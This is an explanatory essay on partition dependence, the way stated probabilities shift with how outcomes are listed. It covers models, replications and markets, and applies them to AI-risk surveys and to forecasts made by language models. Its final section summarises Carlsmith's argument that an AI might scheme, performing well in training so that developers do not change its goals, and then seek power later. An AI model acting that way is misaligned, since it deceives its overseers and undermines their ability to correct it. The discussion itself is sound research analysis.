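
judged probability = w × underlying belief + (1 − w) × the event's share of the cells

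*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (Clemen and Ulu, 2008) proposes a model of this form. The weight w ranges from 0, where the answer is the ignorance prior, to 1, where the list makes no difference to the answer.

Suppose you believe catastrophe has a 30 percent chance, and w, the weight on that belief, is 0.7. Your belief then contributes 21 percentage points to your answer whatever the list, but the contribution from the equal share depends on how the outcomes are divided. If the list contains only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the equal share is one half, which adds 15 points and makes your answer 36 percent. If catastrophe is one cell in ten, it adds 3 points, for 24 percent. If four of five cells are catastrophic, it adds 24 points, for 45 percent.

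Fox and Rottenstreich's own formula, which Fox and Levav restate, uses odds instead:

judged odds = (cells for ÷ cells against)^(1 − λ) × (evidence for ÷ evidence against)^λ

Here λ plays the role of w. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the formula into a weighted average of log odds. To compare the two formulas, we treat a belief of 30 percent as evidence of 3 to 7. The table shows the results with both weights at 0.7, for this belief and for a belief that catastrophe has only a 1 in 1,000 chance.

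| List | Belief 30%, weighted average | Belief 30%, odds | Belief 0.1%, weighted average | Belief 0.1%, odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 36% | 36% | 15% | 0.8% |
| Catastrophe is one cell in ten | 24% | 22% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Catastrophe is four cells in five | 45% | 46% | 24% | 1.2% |

The choice of formula hardly matters for a belief of 30 percent, but it matters a great deal for a belief of 0.1 percent. Under the weighted average, a person whose w stays at 0.7 can't give less than 15 percent to anything on a two-cell list, even a claim they are sure is false. People obviously can give less, so either their w gets close to 1 when they are sure of something, or the odds formula is better for small probabilities. Explaining a skeptic's 15 percent as a distorted 0.1 percent would therefore require the weighted average in the range where it is least believable.

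Suleymanov's model offers a reason for the pull toward equal probabilities. It assumes that people want to report what they believe but also like to stay noncommittal, and equal probabilities are the least committal answer. The best compromise is to raise the believed probability of each cell to the power λ, then rescale the results to add up to 1. This gives the same answers as the odds formula when the catastrophic cells are all as likely as each other and so are the harmless ones.

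Suleymanov's model gives different answers from the other formulas when some of the cells are far-fetched. Suppose you assign 29.7 percent to one serious catastrophe, 0.1 percent to each of three far-fetched ones, and the remaining 70 percent to a single harmless cell. Because four of the five cells are catastrophic, the other formulas raise your answer from 30 percent to 45 or 46 percent. Suleymanov's model raises it only to about 37 percent, barely above the two-cell answer. If he is right, adding scenarios that nobody takes seriously won't change people's probabilities much in either direction.

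Suleymanov tested the model on data from Daniel Benjamin and colleagues, who asked people how many heads would come up in ten tosses of a fair coin. The test is useful because the correct probabilities are easy to calculate. The best-fitting λ was about 0.23, close to equal division, for 104 customers at a Pittsburgh food court, and about 0.69 for 308 students at Berkeley.

Even among the students, the pull toward equal probabilities depended on how the outcomes were divided. When the outcomes were "fewer than five heads", "exactly five" and "more than five", they gave each close to a third, although exactly five heads has a probability of only about 25 percent. When the outcomes were 0 to 3 heads, 4, 5, 6, and 7 to 10, they moved away from equal shares and exaggerated the differences between the true probabilities. Suleymanov therefore lets the weight λ change with the partition. This fits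 the data much better, but it means we can't assume that a weight from one question holds for another.

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* explains the pull toward equal shares more charitably, as a reasonable precaution for someone with little information. It proposes that people judge a probability by imagining a few cases, and hedge because they know a few cases can mislead. Suppose you imagine seven futures, and on average 30 percent of them, or 2.1, are catastrophic. To hedge, you add 1.5 catastrophic futures and 1.5 harmless ones. Your average estimate is then 3.6 out of 10, or 36 percent, the same answer that the weighted average gives for a two-cell list. If you had imagined 97 futures, the same hedge would have moved your average estimate only to 30.6 percent.

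Hedging toward one half makes people's answers inconsistent when they judge several events separately. Suppose there are four mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe, and you think each has a 7.5 percent chance. You hedge each one toward one half and say about 20 percent. Your four answers add up to 81 percent, although you would say 36 percent if asked about catastrophe as a whole. Suleymanov makes a similar point about experiments in which nobody tells participants that their answers must add up to 100 percent. The totals tend to exceed 100 percent, probably because people compare each event only with its own absence.

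### What survived replication

Fox and Rottenstreich's samples were small, with as few as 42 people in one experiment. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, registered their plan in advance and repeated most of the experiments with 603 Americans recruited online. Each participant answered all the questions, either in the two-outcome wording or in the wording that suggests more outcomes. The table gives the median answers.

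| Event | Two-outcome wording | Many-outcome wording | Equal share on the longer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day next week | 23.75% | 15% | 14% |
| Michigan wins the women's lacrosse title | 20% | 15% | 14% |
| IBM rises more than any other Dow stock | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| The warmest day falls on a weekday | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| The applicant gets a job offer | 70% | 50% | 10% |

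All five differences were in the predicted direction. The weekday and job questions showed clear effects, and the Sunday question showed a clear but weaker one. The lacrosse result was significant on the main test but not on a second one, and the stock question showed no reliable difference.

The effects were also generally smaller than in the original. The gap between the two wordings was 0.25 standard deviations for the Sunday question, compared with an estimated 0.55 for the three original questions of that kind combined. For the weekday question, it fell from 0.87 to 0.48. Only the job question came close to the original, at 0.40 compared with 0.47.

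The effect on choices disappeared. The gamble on IBM was taken by 21 percent of participants with the two-outcome wording and 24 percent with the other, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original effect. The original experiment paid some participants according to their choices, whereas Ding and Feldman paid everyone a fixed amount. That could explain why the results differ, though the original result was weak.

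Ding and Feldman also checked whether the stock question's place in the survey had affected the answers. People who answered it first did show a difference between the wordings on one test, but not on another at the stricter threshold the researchers had set. They concluded that order probably mattered very little.

Many participants thought of seven days whichever wording they read. With the seven-outcome wording of the Sunday question, 48 percent answered within five percentage points of 1/7. With the two-outcome wording, 34 percent still did, and only 19 percent answered close to one half. Changing the wording evidently leads some people, but not all, to divide the outcomes differently.

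If we assume that everyone used the list their question's wording suggested, we can estimate the pull toward equal shares, 1 − w, from the average answers. The weighted-average formula gives about 0.47 for the weekday question, 0.31 for the job question, 0.15 for the Sunday question, and less than 0.1 for the lacrosse and stock questions. The w of 0.7 in the catastrophe example is therefore realistic, but so are 0.5 and 0.95. Some people didn't use the suggested list, so the true pull may be stronger than these estimates.

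Ding and Feldman call the replication "mostly successful", but FORRT, an organization that promotes open research, lists it as mixed in its replication database, under *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*. Ding and Feldman had decided that success meant confirming at least three of the four experiments. The Sunday, lacrosse and stock questions made up one experiment, and only after the analysis did they settle that two out of three would count as confirming it. The verdict depends a little on how the results are grouped, since the replication confirmed three of the four experiments but four of the six questions.

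It now seems well established that the probabilities people state in numbers depend on how the outcomes are divided. It is less clear whether the division also affects what people do.

### Does knowledge protect people?

In two of their five studies, Fox and Clemen found that people leaned less toward equal shares when they knew more about the subject of the question. But even the leading experts in decision analysis in their final study, whose work includes helping other people estimate probabilities, leaned toward equal shares.

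Suleymanov lists studies that found partition dependence among professional forecasters, lawyers, doctors, restaurant managers and options traders. The traders chose as the standard theory of rational choice prescribes when they knew the probabilities, but when they had to judge the probabilities themselves, their choices depended on how the outcomes were divided.

Fox and Levav tested how people judge probabilities with partial information. They gave business students the season records of two baseball teams, the Dodgers (65 wins and 54 losses) and the Mets (54 and 65), who were about to play in Los Angeles on Saturday and Sunday. Some students estimated the chance that the Dodgers would win both games, assuming that they won at least one. Others estimated the same chance assuming that the Dodgers did not lose both, which means the same thing. The first wording suggests two outcomes, and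 the second suggests three: win both, win only on Saturday, or win only on Sunday.

Most students gave a probability higher than an equal share, as they should for the stronger team playing at home. But their starting point seems to have depended on the wording. Of those who read "win at least one", 70 percent gave an answer between 50 and 75 percent, compared with 44 percent of those who read "do not lose both".

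In a 2006 paper, Kelly See, Fox and Rottenstreich tested whether direct experience removes the pull toward equal probabilities. As Fox and Levav describe the experiments, people watched colored shapes flash on a computer screen and then judged how likely various features were. Black was one of two colors, and triangles were one of four shapes. Even when black objects and triangles had appeared equally often, people's answers moved toward one half for black and one quarter for triangles. The pull was weaker when people had longer to watch.

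So experience reduces partition dependence, and the experience that helped in this case was seeing how often things happened. AI researchers know far more than other people about how the systems work, and that knowledge may well help them too. But nobody has observed how often advanced AI leads to catastrophe, so we can't assume that AI expertise reduces partition dependence as much as long exposure to the colored shapes did.

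In surveys, experts' earlier answers can also distort their later ones. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, model an expert's answer as an average of their underlying probability, an equal share for each listed outcome, and their answers to earlier questions. An expert who has just answered 40 percent may stay too close to 40 on the next question, even if the list of outcomes has changed.

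### Do markets correct it?

Economists have good reason to expect markets to do better than individuals. If careless bettors make an outcome too expensive, better-informed ones can profit by betting against it, which should bring the price down. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues, 2013) looked for partition dependence in four kinds of market.

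They ran two of the studies themselves. One was a two-hour laboratory experiment, and the other was a field experiment lasting several weeks, in which people traded claims on the 2006 basketball playoffs and the soccer World Cup. Caltech, Colin Camerer's university, gives the example of the Miami Heat. One group could bet on whether the team would win 4 to 7 playoff games, 8 to 11, or some other number. Another group had a single claim covering 4 to 11. A claim's price shows how likely traders think that outcome is, so the two narrow claims together should have cost the same as the broad one, but they cost more.

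Each group traded only within its own market, so nobody could profit by selling the two narrow claims and buying the broad one. The experiment shows that trading over one list doesn't remove the effect of that list, but it didn't test whether the effect would last if people could trade across both.

The other studies used real markets. In 153 markets run by Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs, people bet on economic statistics, and the prices were consistent with traders leaning toward giving each outcome the same probability. Across 6.3 million starts in horse races between 1992 and 2001, bettors overestimated long shots more when fewer horses were running, as we would expect if they leaned toward giving each horse a one-in-five chance in a field of five and a one-in-eleven chance in a field of eleven.

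Caltech explains the racing result by saying that a horse's chance of winning doesn't depend on the size of the field. Taken literally, this is doubtful, since most horses would do better against four rivals than against ten. The useful comparison is between horses that have the same chance of winning but run in fields of different sizes. The researchers acknowledge that each study could have its own explanation, but they argue that no single alternative explains all four. This argument is fairly strong, because the markets had little in common apart from how they divided the outcomes.

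Markets on these questions also let people learn from misjudging the odds, because they lose money once the basketball season ends, the government publishes the statistics or the horse race finishes. A market on AI catastrophe would lack this advantage because, as Chivers noticed about betting against the stock market, nobody could collect winnings after human extinction.

### Would a range help?

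Someone who distrusts single numbers might give a range instead, such as "between 5 and 40 percent". A range could in principle avoid partition dependence, because a person who sees two reasonable ways to divide the outcomes can make the range wide enough to include the probabilities that result from both.

Michael Smithson and Carl Segale tested this in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* (2009) by asking people without special training for a lower and an upper probability. The ranges people gave also shifted with the partition. However, when the wording suggested one partition and the correct answer required another, some people widened their ranges to cover both. For the question about Sunday, such a range would run from 14 to 50 percent.

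A person who did the same with the list of two AI futures and the list of a hundred would put the probability of catastrophe between 1 and 50 percent. They would no longer be relying on a single list, but their range would still come from the lists rather than from anything they knew about AI.

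## How far do published estimates of AI risk depend on the way the question is divided?

Anyone who surveys people about AI risk must first decide which outcomes to list. If experts, like other people, lean toward giving each listed outcome an equal probability, a yes-or-no question about catastrophe pulls their estimates toward 50 percent, far above what most of them believe. A list with one catastrophe and many harmless futures pulls their estimates toward a small number, and a list made up mostly of disasters pulls them toward a large one. Researchers have published estimates based on several kinds of question, so we can get some idea of how much the format matters.

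### Five bands or one question

The median of 5 to 10 percent that Alexander quoted to Cowen probably comes from AI Impacts, a group in Berkeley that surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and its *FAQ* describes the results as still to come.

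The 2023 survey included two kinds of question about disaster. In the first, respondents assumed that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100 percent probability among five bands for the long-run effect on humanity. The bands were "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)", good on balance, roughly neutral, bad on balance, and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

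At the end of the survey, each respondent also got one of three yes-or-no questions, chosen at random, and was asked for the probability of "yes". The first was whether AI advances will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second was whether this will happen through "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third was the same as the first, but with a limit of 100 years.

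| Question | Equal share | Median answer | Respondents at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five bands, "extremely bad" | 20% | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment | 50% | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through loss of control | 50% | 10% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 50% | 5% | 41% |

The typical answer was close to 5 percent with either format, but all three yes-or-no questions got more answers of 10 percent or higher. The means differ more, at 9 percent for "extremely bad" and, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 16.2 percent for the first extinction question.

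This is what we would expect if some researchers leaned toward equal shares. The differences in meaning should mostly have had the opposite effect, because "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and the five-band question assumes that extremely capable machines exist. But the yes-or-no question always came later, and respondents may have become more worried as they worked through the survey.

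The median answer to the loss-of-control question was twice the median answer to the first, even though extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any cause. The number of outcomes doesn't explain the difference, because each question has two, and dividing the probability equally would give one half in both cases. The likelier explanation is the one Tversky and Koehler offered for unpacking, that naming a cause reminds people of reasons to think the event could happen.

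Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the framing of the extinction questions. The criticism is somewhat persuasive about the mean of 16.2 percent but much less so about the median, because researchers also gave a median of 5 percent when extinction was an example in one of five bands. AI Impacts adds that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median as everyone else, so the number doesn't come from a few committed pessimists.

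O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* One question, which offered no list of answers, was "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK published a piece titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. But people can think extinction has a 5 percent chance and still name misinformation, which they can already see, as their main worry. Open questions are also biased because they count only what comes to mind first.

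Lists have the opposite problem, because few people add to them. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of eleven AI scenarios deserves, and only 115 filled in the "other" option.

Opinion may also have changed since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, only 35 percent said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The two questions differ, so the increase may not all reflect a change of opinion.

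### A worked correction

Suppose that the weighted-average formula from the partition experiments describes AI researchers, and that all of them give the same weight w to their underlying belief. The formula then also applies to their mean answer. On the five-band list, the equal share contributes 20 × (1 − w) percentage points to the mean of 9 percent, and the underlying belief contributes the rest. On a yes-or-no question, the equal share would contribute 50 × (1 − w) points.

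| Weight on belief (w) | Underlying belief behind a mean of 9% | Mean the same belief would give on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8.4% | 10.5% |
| 0.85 | 7.1% | 13.5% |
| 0.70 | 4.3% | 18% |

For example, with a weight of 0.85 on the belief, the equal share supplies 3 of the 9 points. The other 6 are 85 percent of the belief, so the belief is about 7.1 percent. On the yes-or-no question, the belief again supplies 6 points and the equal share supplies 7.5, for a total of 13.5 percent.

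If we assume the two questions describe the same event, we can use the survey itself to estimate the weights on equal shares and on belief. The means differ by 7.2 points and the equal shares by 30, so the weight on equal shares is 7.2/30, or 0.24. The weight on belief is therefore 0.76, which is within the range from the replication by Ding and Feldman. The underlying belief is then about 5.5 percent.

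The medians show that the formula can't describe everyone. A researcher who answers 5 percent to a yes-or-no question can't have given equal shares a weight of more than 0.1, because a tenth of 50 percent is 5 percent. Perhaps most respondents gave equal shares little weight, and a minority answered 50 percent because "it either happens or it doesn't". If about 18 percent of respondents gave that answer to the yes-or-no question and the rest still averaged 9 percent, the mean would rise to about 16 percent, and the median might not change.

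The odds formula also implies a smaller correction for people who give low answers. With a weight of 0.7, someone who says 5 percent on the five-band list has an underlying belief of about 2.6 percent and would answer 7.4 percent to a yes-or-no question. We can't say exactly what researchers would believe without the format's influence, but the corrections in this example are a few percentage points.

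### Who answers matters more

*Views on AI Existential Risk* describes an event at Harvard where answers differed much more between groups of people than between versions of the question. The audience answered a question adapted from the first extinction question, and their mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent, more than three times the mean for AI researchers. The comparison is imperfect because the wording wasn't identical, the audience chose from ranges instead of typing a number, and they had decided to attend an event about AI risk.

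The disagreement is even larger among people who forecast professionally or as a serious hobby. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks to humanity, which Grace and colleagues summarize. Superforecasters, who have done unusually well in past forecasting contests, gave a median probability of 0.38 percent for human extinction from AI by 2100. AI experts gave 3 percent and general experts on existential risk 4.75 percent.

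Correcting for the format could widen the disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and experts, in which the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent and the skeptical group put it at 0.12 percent. If both groups' answers were pulled toward one half, undoing this using the odds formula with a weight of 0.7 gives underlying beliefs of about 12 percent for the concerned group and about 0.007 percent for the skeptical group. The correction increases the ratio between the two groups from about 170 to about 1,800.

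The answer format can affect estimates far more than the list of outcomes. The tournament's organizers also asked college graduates about existential risk from AI. They told some of them the odds of a few rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". These graduates gave probabilities nearly a million times lower than those who answered in the ordinary way.

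AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its median. A researcher who believes the chance is one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole number would probably choose 0 or 1 percent rather than 5. The effect is also extreme, and AI Impacts knows of only one study that has found it. These are good reasons not to replace 5 percent with a tiny number, but an effect this large is still alarming for anyone who wants to use ordinary people's estimates.

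### Dividing the future into scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results from May and June 2026 and defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. This definition is broader than extinction but doesn't cover permanent disempowerment without mass death.

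The panelists estimated the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 under different scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The median expert estimate was 2 percent if progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and 10 percent if progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

Neither figure is an estimate of the overall risk. That would also require the probability of each scenario, which the panel's first survey seems to provide. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave 23 percent to rapid progress and 28 percent to slow progress, which leaves 49 percent for moderate progress. If the risk under moderate progress is between 2 and 10 percent, the overall risk is between about 3.8 and 7.8 percent.

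The 23 and 28 percent are the panelists' predictions of what share of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for reality. They aren't probabilities. A panelist could be certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" and still think it has almost no chance of being the most popular choice, just as someone could expect a candidate to get 23 percent of the vote and be sure the candidate will lose. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the figures as probabilities, and changed the wording after critics pointed out the problem.

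The "best match" wording also obscures the range of outcomes the list covers. Someone who expects AI to progress less than the slow scenario describes still has to choose "slow", because the list has no lower option.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports another survey, in which the panel spread its probability over ten levels of impact that AI might have on society by 2040. The levels come from a scale devised by Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave 35 percent to level 8, 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10. These three levels got 70 percent in total, compared with 30 percent under equal division, so the experts clearly didn't divide their probability evenly across the scale.

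This list of AI futures doesn't include catastrophe as a separate item. A world where AI cures most diseases and a world where it kills everyone could both be at level 10, so the 11 percent for that level is neither an estimate of the risk of catastrophe nor an upper limit on it.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters estimated the risk of catastrophe by 2100 both by cause and overall, counting an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. Their median probabilities were 4 percent for nuclear war, 2.13 percent for AI, 1 percent for natural pathogens, 0.8 percent for engineered pathogens, and 0.05 percent for other disasters without a human cause. These add up to about 8 percent. Their median for a catastrophe from any cause was 9.05 percent.

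Most people's probability estimates for separate outcomes add up to more than they should, but these forecasters' estimates didn't. This is only rough evidence, because medians don't have to add up even when every forecaster is consistent, and the forecasters could check their answers against each other. The low estimates are more informative. If the superforecasters had given a probability of one half even 5 percent weight in each answer, every answer would have been at least 2.5 percent, and four of the five were lower.

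The newer panel's estimates depend heavily on how the event is defined. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event. The same panel gave only a 5 percent chance, even assuming rapid progress, that an AI catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. An estimate quoted for "AI disaster" could therefore be off by a factor of twelve if the event isn't specified.

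### Does talking about destruction make people pessimistic?

Cowen's criticism that pessimists talk themselves into gloom is also a claim about unpacking. People who discuss a virus, a coup by machines and a gradual loss of control have described catastrophe in more detail, and the experiments suggest this would often raise their estimates.

The AI Impacts survey gives the claim some support, because researchers who had thought more about AI's social impact gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities of disaster than those who had thought less. But we can't tell whether thinking made them pessimistic or people who were already worried spent more time thinking. The Harvard audience had a mean estimate of 50.5 percent before the event, so people who seek out discussions of AI risk may already be very pessimistic. And if the arguments for worry are good, people should become more worried as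 they learn about them.

Thinking in detail can also produce reasons for optimism. When LEAP panelists explained their forecasts, some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Someone who listed ways for such rules to come about would probably end up less worried. Unpacking therefore supports Cowen's claim only if destruction is easier to elaborate than safety, which isn't obviously true for people who have spent years working on safety.

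Even if Cowen is right about the psychology, it doesn't follow that the pessimists' original estimates were more accurate. The mechanics who saw a shortened fault tree underestimated the causes it left out. Someone who has never thought about how AI could cause a catastrophe may be making the same mistake. Discussion might correct it or push them too far the other way.

### An experiment on the list itself

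AI Impacts has shown experimentally that wording affects forecasts about AI. It asked half of the respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability of happening, and the other half for the probability that it would happen by a given year. The first group's answers implied a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 17 years, while the second group's implied the same chance within 34 years.

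The gap was even larger between two questions about nearly the same achievement. Researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they gave the same chance for every *occupation* only by 2116. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents had considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem further away. But only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so thinking about specific jobs may not explain the whole gap.

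These comparisons don't measure the effect of splitting the same AI outcomes into different numbers of categories. The five-band and yes-or-no questions come closest, but they differ in too many other ways. A direct test would randomly assign researchers to different lists of outcomes, use one definition of catastrophe throughout, and require each researcher's probabilities to add up to 100 percent. One group would see "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", another would see catastrophe and four harmless outcomes, and a third would see four kinds of catastrophe and one harmless outcome.

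For someone whose underlying belief is 5 percent, with a weight of 0.85 on that belief, the two formulas predict these answers:

| List | Weighted average | Odds formula |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 12% | 7.6% |
| Catastrophe is one cell in five | 7% | 6.2% |
| Catastrophe is four cells in five | 16% | 9.2% |

A fourth group would see a list that splits catastrophe by something irrelevant, such as the quarter of the year in which it begins. This creates four catastrophic cells without suggesting any new way for AI to kill people. If estimates still rose, the number of cells would be the cause. If they rose only when the cells described different dangers, the cause would more likely be the reasons to expect catastrophe that those descriptions brought to mind.

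To test Cowen's claim as well, the experimenters could ask one group of other researchers to spend ten minutes describing how AI might destroy humanity, and a second group to spend ten minutes describing how people might stay in control, then ask everyone the same yes-or-no question. If Cowen is right about the asymmetry, the first group's answers should change more. With about 250 people per group, the experiment would have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Ding and Feldman found for the hottest-day question. AI Impacts recruited enough researchers in 2023 to fill ten such groups.

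### How to correct for the list

The simplest remedy is to ask about the same event using several different lists of outcomes. If the answers agree, the choice of list probably doesn't have much effect. If they differ, we can use the difference to estimate the pull toward equal shares, as in the example with the AI Impacts means. Giving each list to different people is better, because someone who has just answered one version may repeat the number to seem consistent.

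*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* bases a correction on the differences between a person's answers. To see why differences help, suppose you privately give 5 percent to an extremely bad outcome and 15 percent to one that is bad but not extremely bad. Your weight on belief is 0.8, so on any yes-or-no question you add 10 points to 80 percent of your belief. You would then answer:

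- 14 percent for "extremely bad"
- 26 percent for "bad or extremely bad"
- 22 percent for "bad, but not extremely bad"

The first two answers imply that the outcome in between has a probability of 26 − 14, or 12 percent. The pull toward one half adds the same amount to both answers, so it cancels when we subtract. When we ask about that outcome directly, you say 22 percent, so the pull adds 10 points. This is half of 1 − w, so your weight w must be 0.8. Subtracting 10 points from your first answer leaves 4, and dividing that by 0.8 gives your original belief of 5 percent.

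Clemen and Ulu, who proposed the method, report preliminary evidence that it reduces partition dependence. But the calculation assumes that their weighted-average model holds and that the same pull affects all three answers. The model seems to fail for very small probabilities, and there the calculation could easily produce a negative number.

Prava and colleagues use their model of experts' answers to correct those answers statistically after a survey. They fitted the model to two sets of data and found that the biases depended on the order of the questions and on whether the questions appeared on the same page. Earlier answers affected later ones even in carefully designed questionnaires, which is a reason to estimate the bias rather than assume good design has removed it. In the AI Impacts survey, for example, someone who answered 5 percent on the five-band question may have stayed close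 to 5 percent on the extinction question, which would hide some of the difference between the formats.

Another problem arises when experts choose their own lists of possible futures. Suppose one expert gives 6 percent to catastrophe and divides the rest among four harmless futures, while another gives 8 percent to an AI takeover, 6 percent to deliberate misuse and 86 percent to everything else. Bordley's *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently* addresses this problem. A simple approach is to add the second expert's figures for the two disasters, which gives 14 percent, and average this with the first expert's 6 percent to get 10 percent. To get separate figures for takeover and misuse, we can divide the 10 percent in the second expert's ratio of 8 to 6.

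But the experts' beliefs may be closer than their estimates. Catastrophe is one cell in five for the first expert and two cells in three for the second. If both give their beliefs a weight of 0.85, the weighted-average formula puts those beliefs at about 3.5 and 4.7 percent. The gap shrinks from 8 percentage points to little more than 1, and the average estimate of 10 percent is more than twice what either expert believes. Averaging the estimates removes the effect of the lists only if one list raises its expert's estimate by as much as the other lowers it.

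### Language models as forecasters

People increasingly use language models to make forecasts, and a model's answers can also depend on how someone divides the question. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of LLaMA-2, all now old, on 24 pairs of events. For one pair, they asked for the probability that a random day in England would be rainy, that it would be cold but not rainy, and that it would be rainy or cold. The first two probabilities should add up to the third.

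The models' answers often failed such tests, in the same pattern as people's answers. One explanation is that models shift each probability toward one half, as people seem to, so the sum of the first two includes two shifts and the third probability includes only one. Larger models made smaller errors, although none was perfectly consistent.

More recent models are better at some of this. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-5 broke the rules in 18.8 percent of its judgments, compared with 58.5 percent for people. Jhang's own experiments, on models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, compare ways of asking for a probability. In one example, the model read about a keen hiker and birdwatcher and estimated the chance that he both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. It answered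 2 percent when Jhang asked for one number, and an average of 1.925 percent when Jhang asked for five estimates with weights.

The formats didn't always give such similar results. In a later experiment, asking for weights increased the models' average error by 2.75 percentage points on problems with a calculable answer. Jhang also tested questions with three options that covered every possibility. One method asked for all three probabilities in one reply, without requiring them to add up to 100 percent, and then rescaled them. This reduced one measure of error, but the experiment didn't confirm that it made the forecasts more accurate.

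Testing how much an estimate depends on the list of possible futures is more practical with a language model than with a panel of experts. A researcher can ask the model about the same AI catastrophe under hundreds of different lists, starting a new session each time so that it has no earlier answer to repeat. To average the answers, the researcher would still have to decide which lists to include, and using mostly lists of disasters would probably give a higher average than using mostly lists of harmless futures.

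## Do arguments for high AI risk make the same mistake?

Counting possibilities can also make AI look very dangerous. Someone can list the goals an AI might have and reason that, because few are good for people and many are bad, the AI will probably have a bad one. If a list of ninety-nine harmless futures is no evidence of safety, the same objection applies to treating ninety-nine harmful goals as evidence of danger, unless goals differ from futures in some way that matters.

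### Carlsmith's argument about scheming

Current AI systems are neural networks, whose behavior depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers usually start with random parameters and train the network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts them slightly to improve the network's score. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether an advanced AI might get good scores in training in order to gain power later, which he calls scheming.

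Suppose the developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins during a training session. The AI could do well because it wants coins from that session, because it wants something that nearly always comes with them, or because it wants the reward itself. But an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible over all time might also collect the coins, so that its developers don't change its goals before it can act on them. So might an AI that wants staples, or happiness. The argument is then:

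1. An AI that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to get a high reward.
2. If scheming is a good strategy, a schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still get a high reward.
3. So, among the AIs that get a high reward, there are "more" schemers than non-schemers.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

Carlsmith calls the direct step from 3 to 4 the strict counting argument, and he doesn't trust it. He compares it to guessing where Bob went for dinner. In a town with ten Chinese restaurants, one Mexican and one Thai, the chance that Bob ate Chinese food is 83 percent if every restaurant is equally likely, but 33 percent if every cuisine is. Bob may also prefer Mexican food, just as training may favor one class of AIs over another, even if the favored class has few members.

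Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be "lots of ways" to end up with a schemer that gets a high reward, so unless we have good reason to think training won't produce one, we should take the possibility seriously. The number of goals still matters somewhat in this argument. An AI could in principle do well in training because it wants its developers to get raises, but Carlsmith wouldn't give that story much weight, because it involves only one peculiar goal. He admits that the hazy argument is unprincipled but says it still moves him. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25 percent, assuming that developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed AI that is somewhat more capable than humans and understands its own situation.

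He also explains how counting possibilities can mislead. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a car, but factories build cars all the time. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like, and each step of training can halve the set of candidates. A hundred steps would cancel the schemers' numerical advantage, and training a very large model may take more than a million steps.

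This helps only if training selects against schemers, and Carlsmith thinks it may. A schemer has to work out that behaving well serves its plans. If this takes ten of the 10,000 steps a network can perform in sequence, it uses 0.1 percent of them. A schemer can also have a simpler goal, which takes fewer parameters to represent, but Carlsmith estimates that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth of a large model's parameters. He therefore guesses that the extra reasoning hurts a schemer more than the simpler goal helps it, though he calls this a toy calculation.

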